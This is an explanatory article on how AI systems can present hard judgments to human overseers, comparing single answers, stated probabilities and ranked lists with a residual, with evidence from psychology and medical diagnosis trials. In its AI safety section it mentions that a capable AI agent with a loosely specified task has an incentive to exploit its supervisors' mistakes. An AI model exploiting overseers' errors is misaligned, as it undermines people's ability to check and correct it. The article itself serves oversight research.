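# Single answers, probabilities and ranked lists of alternatives: how AI should present hard judgments to the people who check them

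## What can an AI show its overseer besides a single answer?

AI systems now help with judgments that people used to make alone, such as which disease explains a patient's symptoms, what a photograph shows or why a computer system broke down. In many settings, a human overseer still decides whether to accept, correct or reject the AI's judgment. On hard questions, the overseer often lacks the ability or time to work out the answer independently, so how the AI presents its judgment matters a great deal. The AI can give one conclusion, attach a probability to it, or list several conclusions in order of likelihood. A good format helps the overseer notice and correct the AI's errors without rejecting its correct answers.

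### One server failure, three formats

Suppose a company's web server stops responding and an engineer asks an AI why. The AI could reply in any of these ways:

- Memory leak.
- Memory leak, 55%.
- Memory leak, 55%; cache misconfiguration, 25%; failing disk, 10%; something else, 10%.

An AI diagnosing a software fault might give an engineer a single answer, such as "memory leak" (the program holds on to memory it no longer needs). The engineer knows at once what to look for, but cannot see how doubtful the diagnosis is, because the AI would give the same answer whether it put the probability at 55% or 99%.

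"Memory leak, 55%" is still a single answer, since it gives only one conclusion. The engineer knows that the diagnosis could easily be wrong, but not which other causes make up the remaining 45%. One rival cause might account for nearly all of it, and a five-minute test might settle the question, or it might be spread over thirty obscure faults.

With the ranked list, an engineer who finds memory use steady can move on to the cache settings. The last entry, "something else, 10%", is the residual, which is the probability that the right answer is not listed. Without a residual, a list looks complete even when it isn't. The full list still gives no evidence for any entry, and it is ordered only by likelihood. A failing disk can destroy data, so it may deserve the first check even if its probability is only 10%.

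Researchers also study two related formats. A prediction set is a list of possible answers whose length varies from case to case so that it contains the right answer at a chosen rate. A step-by-step explanation, which some papers call a chain-of-thought explanation, gives the overseer the reasoning for one conclusion only.

The software company Atlassian already uses a tool that ranks possible origins of an outage, each with its evidence and a score. Its engineers describe the tool in *The problem* (2026), an article for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. In one sample output, the tool identifies a payment service as the origin, with "Confidence: 0.87". This figure is a weighted sum of two scores, which measure how closely the anomalies cluster in time and how well they follow the chain of dependencies between services. The formula does not ensure that 87% of such hypotheses are correct.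 The engineers report that responders will not act on the score alone and want to see the evidence behind it.

### How often the list contains the answer

Top-1 accuracy is how often the right answer comes first on the list, and top-k accuracy is how often it comes among the first k. Researchers also use the term "coverage" for how often the right answer appears anywhere on the list.

The right answer can be on a model's ranked list much more often than it is first. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested AMIE, a Google language model tuned for diagnosis, on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. AMIE put the right diagnosis first in 89 cases (a top-1 accuracy of about 29%) and somewhere in its top ten in 177 (a top-10 accuracy of about 59%). So in 88 cases, a single answer would have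 been wrong but the list included the right one. In the other 125, the right diagnosis was not on the list. The cases were diagnostic puzzles and the model is no longer new, so neither percentage is a guide to everyday practice today.

Top-k accuracy measures how often the right answer is among the first k entries on a list. It never falls as k grows, which makes long lists look good, but an overseer given ten entries still has to tell the right one from nine wrong ones.

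A short list of alternatives can omit the right answer more often than not. Meta's *Leveraging AI for efficient incident response* (2024) describes a system that narrows thousands of recent code changes to five suspects, with a fine-tuned Llama 2 language model doing the final ranking. When Meta ran it on past investigations, the five included the true cause in 42% of them. If the system had also given a probability that the cause was not on its list, that figure should have averaged 58% over those investigations. Meta's engineers recognised that wrong suggestions could mislead their colleagues, and the company withholds answers when the system's confidence is low.

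An experiment with medical students suggests why a list of alternatives should show the residual on its own line. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, had 90 students in Berlin diagnose six simulated patients who were short of breath. Some students received an alphabetical list of 17 possible diagnoses, without probabilities. No AI was involved. Students with a list were right in 75% of cases when it contained the correct diagnosis and in 43% when it did not. Students who had no list and simply gave a final diagnosis were right in 49%. The difference between 43% and 49% could easily be chance. The list had a clearer effect on confidence, which rose by about ten points on a scale from 10 to 100, whether or not the correct diagnosis was listed. The researchers had warned the students that the list might be incomplete,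 so a general warning was not enough to prevent the rise. A residual turns that warning into a number for the specific case, though the experiment did not test whether a number works better.

### Probabilities that match frequencies

A probability is useful to an overseer only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the AI is right. If a calibrated AI gives its first answer 70% in each of ten server failures, about seven of those answers will be right. Likewise, about one in ten of the causes it marks 10% should be the true one, and when it leaves a residual of 10%, the true cause should be missing from the list about one time in ten. Ten cases are too few to check calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated AI would by chance get fewer than six or more than eight right in about three out of ten such batches.

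A language model often gives its probability as a stated confidence, a number written out as part of its answer. These numbers may not be calibrated, and researchers have tried to improve them through training.

The Brier score measures the quality of probabilities in one figure. It is the average, over all cases, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong). Lower scores are better. In the ten-case example, each right answer contributes (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each wrong one (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. With seven right and three wrong, the score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. An overconfident AI that gave 95% to the same ten answers would score 0.27.

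Suppose an AI gave 90% to the seven right answers and 30% to the three wrong ones. Its score would be 0.03, and an overseer would much prefer it because the low probabilities would show which answers were likely to be wrong. Calibration alone does not give the overseer this information. An AI that gives 70% to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its overseer can't use those probabilities to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

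### Accuracy and error-catching

An overseer can fail in two directions. Over-reliance is accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting the advice when it is right. Final accuracy, the share of cases that end with the right answer, mixes the two together. Suppose an AI is right about 80 of 100 server failures, and three overseers handle its answers differently:

| Overseer | AI errors corrected (of 20) | Right answers discarded (of 80) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Final accuracy |
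|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Checks, with mixed results | 12 | 12 | 40% | 15% | 80% |
| Checks well | 12 | 4 | 40% | 5% | 88% |

An overseer who accepts everything matches the AI's accuracy but catches none of its errors. If the overseer alone would have been right in only 60 cases, an experiment that measured accuracy would record a gain of 20 points, all of it from the AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026) likewise argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people who follow every suggestion of an accurate system perform better but are merely complying. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies still compare only the joint accuracy of person and AI with that of the person alone.

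How often people follow an AI does not show whether they follow it when it is right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. On thirty yes-or-no questions, such an AI gets twenty right. People who follow it on exactly those twenty and overrule it on the other ten get all thirty right. People who also follow it twenty times, but on all ten of its errors and only ten of its right answers, get ten right.

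On a yes-or-no question, an overseer who rejects a wrong answer is left with the right one. But the engineer with the broken server, after rejecting "memory leak", still has to find the true cause. Noticing an error and correcting it are separate steps here, and a ranked list might help the engineer correct the error even if it doesn't help with noticing it.

Published rates of over-reliance also depend on how each study defines it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts how many people who first disagreed with the AI switched to its answer when it was wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also requires that the person's first answer was right. Neither measure includes people who made the AI's mistake independently, because agreement from the start doesn't show whether they relied on the AI. Those cases still matter for oversight because the person doesn't catch the error.

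Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices and seven used a simulated AI. An organisation could also test its own staff. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) suggests randomly varying whether the AI or the person has the better answer and observing whose answer people follow.

### The doctor's list

Medicine has used lists of alternatives for much longer than AI has. A differential diagnosis is a doctor's list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings. According to the U.S. National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), doctors typically start with several possibilities and refine the list as information comes in. For each condition, they ask what signs they would expect and whether the patient has them. The list therefore determines which questions and tests come next. Once one or two candidates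 remain, the doctor checks whether the leading diagnosis explains all the findings.

A list also provides a fallback. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* gives the example of a 50-year-old man with sudden, severe chest pain. The most likely explanation is a blocked heart artery. A doctor who has also thought of a tear in the aorta and a clot in the lungs can change course quickly if the heart turns out to be healthy. Some of these conditions are so dangerous that doctors test for them, or even start treatment, when they are unlikely, and a ranking by likelihood does not capture that reasoning.

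The opposite danger is premature closure, which means accepting the first answer that explains the facts without asking whether there is a better one. The National Academies give the example of an emergency doctor who sees a patient with new back pain and immediately settles on a damaged spinal disc. Premature closure can also happen gradually. *Possible Probable Sure Wrong*, a case on the US government's patient safety site PSNet, describes a patient who left hospital with a provisional diagnosis of inflamed blood vessels in the central nervous system. Over the following appointments, the doctors stopped recording the diagnosis as provisional or thinking of it that way. They did not revisit it when contradictory results arrived, and the patient received the wrong treatment for a long time.

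How doctors write the list may matter too. *Editor's Pick*, from UCSF CODEX, a programme on diagnosis at the University of California, San Francisco, summarises a study of children who returned to an emergency department within ten days. Among 303 matched pairs of cases, the error rate was 16.5% when doctors gave reasons for or against each possibility and 27.4% when they only listed the possibilities. The study was observational, so the doctors who gave reasons may have been more careful or had more time.

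### Why AI safety researchers want alternatives kept in view

Something like premature closure also happens when AI systems learn. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio notes that several explanations usually fit the same data, and that even unlimited observation can leave more than one account of what causes what. Maximum likelihood training adjusts a model to make the training data as probable as possible, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn high rewards. Under either of these common methods, a model that has settled on one well-fitting explanation can score as well as a model that weighs ten. Bengio concludes that training will probably settle on one explanation, and probably not the correct one, so the model will sometimes be confidently wrong in new situations, where the explanations lead to different predictions.

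His remedy is Bayesian. The model should give each hypothesis H a weight that depends on how well it explains the data D and how plausible it was beforehand, with simpler hypotheses favoured:

P(H | D) ∝ P(D | H) × P(H)

An AI that has weighted several hypotheses should average all their predictions according to those weights. Suppose two explanations fit equally well, and a proposed action has an 80% chance of causing harm under one and no chance under the other. The average is 40%. A model that had settled on one explanation would report 80% or zero, depending on which one training happened to produce. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) uses a case of this kind, without the figures. It says that under ordinary training a learner is "just as well off" with a single explanation, which shows that nothing prevents a model from settling on one, but not that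 this always happens.

The Bayesian approach can also leave out a plausible hypothesis, which Bengio regards as the most serious kind of error. The omission can make the model confidently wrong about harm, whereas including a false hypothesis only makes it too cautious. Drawing more samples from the model will not reveal the omission, because the model rarely generates the missing hypothesis.

*Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls for AI systems that explicitly track and communicate their uncertainty. One reason is that a capable AI agent with a loosely specified task has an incentive to exploit its supervisors' mistakes. The institute is also interested in models that use formal language to track and update their uncertainty over hypotheses, since ordinary prose can obscure a weak argument and people or software can check a formal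 one more easily. One unsolved problem it lists is how to measure whether a model's spread of hypotheses is the right one.

Bengio's programme remains largely theoretical. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2026, relays critics' doubts that the approach would be as solid in practice or arrive in time to matter. A model that weighs many hypotheses also may not show them to anyone. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest design, a system that takes one statement and returns one probability that it is true. The system can add the intermediate hypotheses it averaged over, and it returns no prediction if it predicts that the answer itself would cause too much harm. An engineer could obtain the server list from such a system by asking about the memory leak, the cache and the disk in turn. Any cause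 that neither the engineer nor the system raised would stay in the residual.

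## Why would seeing alternatives help a person notice an error, and why might it not?

People who have settled on an answer tend to notice evidence for it and overlook evidence against it. An engineer whose AI replies "memory leak" may likewise take any sign of high memory use as confirmation. If the reply also names a cache fault and a failing disk, the engineer has other causes to look for. Experiments since the 1970s suggest that thinking about alternatives can make people less overconfident, but also that people who see an incomplete list greatly underestimate what is missing from it. None of the experiments in this section involved AI, and the participants were forming their own judgments rather than checking someone else's.

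### Reasons against an answer

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked 73 paid volunteers in Oregon to answer general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions, each person chose an answer and gave a probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. For another ten, they wrote down every reason they could think of for and against both answers, and rated the strength of each reason, before doing the same.

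Without the reasons, people gave an average probability of 72.0% but were right only 62.9% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9.1 points. With the reasons, they were overconfident by 2.8 points, and their Brier score improved from 0.246 to 0.209. More of the drop in overconfidence came from accuracy, which rose 4 points to 66.9%, than from average confidence, which fell 2.3 points to 69.7%. However, the rise in accuracy could be due to chance. The probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better, which is what an overseer most needs to spot errors, but that improvement could be due to chance too.

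A second experiment, with 200 volunteers, tested which reasons mattered. This time people chose an answer first, then wrote one reason supporting it, one reason contradicting it, or one of each, before giving a probability. Only those who wrote just a contradicting reason became clearly better calibrated, and they improved less than people had in the first experiment. Writing a supporting reason changed almost nothing, presumably because people were already thinking of supporting reasons. When people wrote one of each, the contradicting reason often only qualified the supporting one.

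People also found it hard to produce contradicting reasons. Eleven of the 66 people in that group wrote mostly supporting reasons, so the researchers excluded them from the main analysis. A ranked list could spare an overseer some of this work by naming the rival answers, although a list of answers alone gives no reasons for them.

Even a good reason for a rival answer may have little effect on confidence. In the first experiment, confidence rose with the strength of the first reason people gave for their chosen answer (a correlation of 0.66), but was uncorrelated with the strength of the first reason for the rejected answer. Koriat and colleagues suggest that writing contradicting reasons lowered confidence in general, while people still relied on supporting reasons to decide which answers deserved more confidence. An overseer who reads the alternatives might likewise feel a little less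 sure, but still judge the AI's first answer by how good the case for it looks.

People show a similar bias when they judge evidence about their opinions. Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two purported studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested a remedy in two experiments, one on how people take in evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers told some of the 150 participants to consider the opposite and gave others materials that made the opposite possibility more prominent. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The altered materials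 are closer to a ranked list, because they put the other possibility in front of people.

Later attempts have been less successful. Goodman-Delahunty (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked some lawyers why they might not achieve their goals in a case, but this did not improve their calibration. Hu and Simmons (2019), in *Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence?*, had people give a probability to every possible outcome before stating their confidence in a prediction. In ten preregistered experiments with 11,157 participants, this usually increased overconfidence, although other researchers had argued that it reduces overconfidence by making people consider outcomes they would otherwise ignore. This is a reason not to ask overseers to fill in the probabilities on a list themselves, though reading an AI's probabilities is a different task.

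Asking people for alternatives also cannot supply an answer they do not know. In the Berlin experiment with breathless patients, Kämmer and colleagues told one group of students, who had no checklist, to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. These students were right in 53% of cases, against 49% for students who gave only a final diagnosis, a difference that could be due to chance. Their lists averaged fewer than four diagnoses and omitted the correct one 31% of the time. When students also had a checklist that contained the correct diagnosis, their own lists omitted it only 11% of the time.

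Ready-made lists do not always help either. *Diagnostic Errors*, a study of trainees in oral and facial surgery, found no clear difference in error scores between those who used checklists of possible diagnoses and those who did not.

### Causes missing from the list

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe their experiments, published in 1978, with a fault tree for a car that will not start. One group of college students saw six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief. A seventh branch covered "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Two other groups did the same with trees that lacked three of the six named branches.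 The researchers told everyone that the named branches probably did not cover all possibilities.

Students who saw the full tree gave 39.0% to the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, and 7.8% to "all other problems". Students who saw the tree without those three branches should have given 46.8% to "all other problems" if they noticed what was missing, but they gave it 14.0%. Most of the missing branches' probability went to the branches that remained, and the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

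The researchers repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience:

| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have become | What people gave it | Share of the missing probability moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
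| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople. The mechanics look somewhat better than that in the last column of the table, where they moved 41% of the missing probability to the right place, compared with 16% for students with the same tree. But the samples of mechanics were tiny (only 13 saw the full tree), and even the mechanics left more than half of the missing probability on the wrong branches.

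A second study replicated the result. It also found that people shown a shortened tree thought starting failures less likely overall, so an incomplete list can make the problem itself seem less likely. Researchers testing AI advice in radiology have since cited the fault-tree result. The engineer with the broken server could make the same mistake and treat a list of three causes, with no entry for other causes, as nearly complete.

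### Why people give "other" too little

The simplest explanation is that people judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and a cause that is not on the page comes to mind less easily. Psychologists call this availability. People might also be unsure where a cause belongs. If the tree has no ignition branch, someone who thinks of a corroded wire may file it under "battery". Or people might reasonably assume that whoever drew the tree included the main causes, in which case a low estimate for "other" would not be a mistake.

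Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied how credible the tree's origin seemed, had people generate causes, and separately had people sort causes into categories. They found that availability was a broad problem and that ambiguous categories added to it. None of the underestimation came from trust in the tree's designer. This suggests that warning overseers not to trust an AI's list would not address the main cause of the underestimation.

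*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* offers another explanation, which is that people start by dividing the probability equally among the categories in front of them and then adjust too little for what they know. Each branch starts at about 14% if there are seven and at 25% if there are four, whichever branches are missing. "Other" would then grow when branches are removed, but not by enough. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of earlier work on this effect, supported the effect but found that it depended more on context than expected. According to *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, the effect also appears when people give a range of probabilities instead of one number.

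A list without probabilities could also lead an overseer to discard right answers. If people do start from an equal split, an overseer who sees five answers may begin near 20% for each, even if the AI considers the first one almost certain. Stated probabilities might prevent this by giving the overseer a better starting point, though the participants in these experiments had to produce the numbers themselves.

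### How naming a possibility makes it seem likelier

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed support theory to explain why judged probabilities change when only the description changes. In their theory, people attach a degree of support to each description of an event, and judge probability by comparing the support for one description with the support for its alternative:

judged probability of A = support for A / (support for A + support for the alternative)

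The theory's central assumption is that a vague description usually gains support when someone spells out what it includes. Suppose an engineer's support is 6 for "memory leak" and 4 for "some other cause", so the engineer judges a memory leak 60% likely. If spelling out the other causes as "a cache fault, a failing disk or anything else" raises their support to 6, the engineer's estimate for a memory leak falls to 50%. The engineer has learned nothing new about the server.

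*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested the theory on doctors and medical students. The researchers gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen, and told them she had only one condition. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half saw the same options plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

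Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. Doctors with the long list gave the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined 69%, and the two figures should have matched. Gastroenteritis received 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one. The doctors with the short list underestimated the probability of the unlisted diagnoses even though "none of the above" covered them, as the students and mechanics did with the car.

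The effect also appeared when each doctor judged only one outcome. The researchers described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each for the probability of one of four outcomes, which together covered every possibility: dying in hospital, leaving hospital but dying within a year, living one to ten years, or living more than ten years. The average probabilities were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%.

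People don't seem to inflate the probability of every outcome a researcher asks about. Redelmeier and colleagues tested this by asking 149 medical students in Toronto about the same patient. Half judged the probability that he would survive his stay in hospital, and half the probability that he would die there. Their averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. When there are only two outcomes, naming one makes the other obvious, so neither gains an advantage. The inflation appears when the alternative is a vague mixture of possibilities, as it is for an overseer who reads "memory leak" and has to imagine everything else the problem could be.

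Naming alternatives can change decisions as well. Another 148 medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache who took steroids for lupus, an immune disease. When the description named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% of the students recommended a CT scan of her head. When it also named four other possibilities, including an infection inside the skull and bleeding around the brain, 32% did. Both versions stated that many diagnoses were possible. The researchers did not say which decision was right for her, so the extra scans could be caught errors or needless tests.

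Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break broad categories into specific possibilities and to compare them at a similar level of detail. A ranked list does this for the overseer. But people judge an alternative more likely once it is named, even if the evidence doesn't support it, so a list can draw the overseer away from a right first answer as well as a wrong one. Naming some causes also makes any cause left off the list seem less likely by comparison.

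### When a list beats a single answer

A simple calculation shows how these effects combine. Suppose the right answer is first on an AI's list in 65% of cases, lower down in 15% and missing in 20%. Let r be the overseer's chance of ending on the right answer when it is first, s the chance when it is lower on the list, and u the chance when it is missing. Then:

final accuracy = 0.65r + 0.15s + 0.20u

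Suppose an overseer sees only the AI's first answer, which is right in 65% of cases. If the overseer keeps 95% of the right answers and finds the truth in 20% of the cases where the AI is wrong, final accuracy is 0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.20, or 68.75%. The table compares this with three possible outcomes of showing a list. All the figures are illustrative.

| What the overseer receives | r | s | u | AI errors corrected | Final accuracy |
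|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 20% | 68.75% |
| List that helps | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 27% | 71.25% |
| List that the overseer never looks beyond | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0 | 17% | 67.75% |
| List with s = 0.40, but the overseer sometimes looks beyond it | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 23% | 69.75% |

In the second row, the list raises the chance of correcting an error from 20% to 50% when the right answer is on it, and halves that chance when the answer is missing. Overall, accuracy rises by 2.5 points. In the third row, the AI's list is the same, but the overseer picks the right alternative slightly less often and never searches beyond the list, so accuracy is one point lower than with a single answer.

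When r is equal for both formats, the list does better if 0.15 × (s − 0.20) is greater than 0.20 × (0.20 − u). This means s must be above about 0.33 if the overseer still finds a missing answer 10% of the time (u = 0.10), and above about 0.47 if the overseer never does (u = 0).

The calculation is most sensitive to r, because the AI's first answer is right in most cases. If seeing the alternatives lowered r from 0.95 to 0.91, the list's 2.5-point advantage would disappear. Support theory suggests this could happen, because naming weak alternatives lowers the probability people assign to a strong first answer.

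The Berlin experiment gives real values for part of this calculation. Compared with having no checklist, a checklist raised students' accuracy by 26 points when it contained the right diagnosis and lowered it by 6 points, to 43%, when it did not. At those rates, a checklist would raise overall accuracy if it contained the right diagnosis in more than about 19% of cases. But the 43% is uncertain. If the true figure were 32%, the low end of the range Kämmer and colleagues report, the threshold would be about 40%.

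These students had no AI answer to check, so we can't use the experiment to estimate r or to tell whether a list works better than a single answer. They could also examine the patient's test results, which may be why they found so many of the diagnoses missing from their checklists. An overseer who can't investigate independently would probably have a much lower u. Students also took longer when their checklist lacked the right diagnosis, spending 4 minutes 20 seconds on a case, compared with 2 minutes 59 seconds without a checklist.

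### What a residual could change

Stating the residual is meant to raise u. In the table's third row, the overseer never looks beyond the list, so accuracy is 67.75%. If stating the residual led the overseer to look beyond the list often enough to find 10% of the missing answers, accuracy would rise to 69.75%, as in the fourth row. Finding 5% would match the accuracy of the single answer.

An AI that lists alternatives should also give a number for the chance that the answer is not on the list. In both the fault-tree experiments and the Stanford experiment, people had a line for everything unlisted and filled in too low a figure. If the AI writes "something else, 20%", the overseer doesn't have to make that estimate, provided that the AI's figure is calibrated.

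A residual also matters more as the overseer rules out answers. In the example, the right answer is missing from the list in 20% of all cases. Once the overseer has correctly rejected the first answer, only 35% of cases remain, so the chance that the right answer is missing rises to 57% (20 out of 35). An overseer who moves straight to the second entry would probably be searching in the wrong place, and may not realise it if they remember the residual as 20%. An AI could help by recalculating the whole list after each test.

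A prominent residual might also make overseers doubt first answers that are right, which would lower r. With these figures, a residual that raised u by ten points would still reduce final accuracy if it lowered r by more than about three points.

A residual that varies from case to case would help the overseer decide when to search further, which a constant 20% could not do. Suppose the AI gave a residual of 60% in 20 of 100 cases and 10% in the other 80, and both figures were calibrated. The right answer would still be missing from 20 lists, but 12 of those lists would be among the 20 cases with the high residual. An overseer who searched beyond the list in only those 20 cases would have a chance to find 12 of the 20 missing answers.

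## What happened when doctors were given machine-made lists of diagnoses?

Doctors who see a machine's list of possible diagnoses tend to do better than doctors without one when the list includes the right diagnosis, and may do worse when it doesn't. These effects partly cancel out, so many experiments have found only small gains, and a trial with 1,204 emergency patients found none. Language models have since produced better lists, and some newer trials report larger gains.

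These studies mostly compare doctors working with and without a machine's help, rather than comparing a list with a single answer. In most of them, the doctors also wrote lists, and the researchers counted a list as right if the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere on it. The results are therefore better evidence of how well a machine helps doctors think of the right diagnosis than of whether it helps them choose it.

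### Diagnostic programs before language models

*Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) tested two early programs, ILIAD and QMR. The user entered a patient's findings, and the program returned a ranked list of diagnoses. At three American medical centres, 216 senior doctors, trainee doctors and medical students each diagnosed nine difficult cases, first alone and then with one of the programs. Their own lists included the right diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before they used the program and in 45.4% afterwards.

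This rise of about six points is the net result of people adding the right diagnosis in 12.0% of cases and dropping it in 6.0%. Those who had already thought of the right diagnosis dropped it about 15% of the time after consulting the program.

Students gained the most. QMR helped more than ILIAD, even though only ILIAD gave a probability for each diagnosis. The programs differed in too many other ways for this to be evidence against giving probabilities. Everyone also looked at each case twice, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look.

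A later program, Isabel, accepts symptoms typed as ordinary text and returns a list of diagnoses to consider. In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* (2006), users made 751 attempts at cases, and in 94 of them (12.5%) they added at least one clinically important diagnosis after consulting Isabel. No user deleted an important diagnosis, but in 44 attempts users removed important tests from their plans.

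### A Japanese trial of a ten-item list

A machine's list usually reaches the doctor along with other help, such as a well-organised medical history. Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) separated the effects of the two in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*. They used a system that questions patients on a tablet before they see a doctor, writes up their medical history and lists ten possible diagnoses.

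Twenty-two doctors at a Japanese university hospital read 16 of these histories, all from real patients. A random half of the doctors also saw the AI's lists. For each case, the doctors had two minutes to write up to three diagnoses, from most to least likely. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI's list contained the right diagnosis in exactly eight of them.

| Cases | Accuracy with the list | Accuracy without the list | Difference |
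|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis on the AI's list | 84.1% | 72.7% | +11 points |
| Right diagnosis missing from the AI's list | 30.7% | 38.6% | −8 points |
| All 16 | 57.4% | 56.3% | +1 point |

Overall, the list made almost no difference, but the study was small, and the true effect could be anything from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 12. The first two rows suggest why the average barely moved. Chance could explain the difference in either row alone, but if the list had no effect, a 19-point gap between the two differences would arise only about 4% of the time. That figure is rough because it treats all 352 answers as independent, although each doctor gave 16 of them.

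In the study, doctors' odds of a right answer were 7.68 times as high when the AI's list contained the right diagnosis. (Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 80% accuracy means odds of 4.) This figure does not measure the benefit of seeing a good list, because it includes the 11 doctors who saw no list. Among those doctors alone, the odds were about four times as high, without the study's adjustments for experience and other factors. The cases the AI got right were easier for everyone. Among doctors who saw the lists, the odds were about 12 times as high.

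If the differences in the table are accurate, a list raises overall accuracy only when it contains the right diagnosis in more than about 41% of cases. In the Berlin experiment with medical students, the threshold was about 19%. The Japanese system is not far above the higher threshold. *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients* examined its use in practice and found the right diagnosis on half of its lists.

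### Omission and commission errors

Harada and colleagues also counted two kinds of mistake among the doctors who saw the lists:

- An omission error occurs when the right diagnosis is on the AI's list but the doctor does not write it down. Doctors made this error in 14 of 88 answers (15.9%).
- A commission error occurs when every diagnosis the doctor writes is wrong and also appears on the AI's list. Doctors made this error in 26 of 176 answers (14.8%).

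Omission errors are a form of under-reliance, and commission errors are a form of over-reliance. The two percentages have different denominators, because an omission error is possible only when the list contains the right diagnosis. A single answer can also count as both, as when a doctor copies three wrong diagnoses from a list and leaves out the right one.

Neither rate measures how much harm the list did. Doctors without the list missed the same diagnoses in 27.3% of answers, compared with 15.9% for doctors who saw it, so the list may have prevented some misses. A doctor can also reach the AI's wrong answer independently, so commission errors need a similar comparison.

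*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, a second analysis of the same experiment, reports on cases where the AI's list lacked the right diagnosis. In those cases, 56.1% of the diagnoses written by doctors who saw the list were on it, compared with 39.9% for doctors who had not seen it. So most of the overlap would have occurred anyway, but seeing the list added 16 percentage points to the share of diagnoses that were wrong and matched the AI's.

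The least experienced doctors seemed the most susceptible. Interns, who were in their first two years after medical school, made commission errors in 25.0% of answers, compared with 12.5% for doctors in specialist training and 9.4% for fully trained doctors. The second analysis found a similar pattern across all cases. Seeing the list raised the share of interns' diagnoses that matched it from 52.5% to 79.3%. For fully trained doctors, the share rose from 56.4% to 63.7%, which could be due to chance. The experiment included only five interns, so their figures depend heavily on a few people.

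### Can doctors tell when the answer is missing?

*Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) tested whether doctors would be more accurate if they were asked whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the list. Twenty doctors read 20 cases from the same Japanese system and saw its ten-item list for each. The researchers asked half of the doctors this question for every case. Again, the right diagnosis was on the list in exactly half of the cases.

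The question did not improve accuracy. Doctors who had to answer it were right in 41.5% of cases and the others in 46%, a difference that could easily be chance. Their answers to the question suggest why:

| | Doctor thought the diagnosis was on the list | Doctor thought it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| On the list (100 judgments) | 87 | 13 |
| Missing (100 judgments) | 64 | 36 |

The doctors noticed only 36 of the 100 missing diagnoses. They thought the diagnosis was missing in about a quarter of all cases, when it was missing in half. Students and mechanics made the same kind of error with the shortened fault trees. The doctors could to some extent tell good lists from bad ones, since they suspected an omission almost three times as often when there was one as when there wasn't. Neither Japanese experiment tested whether a residual would help.

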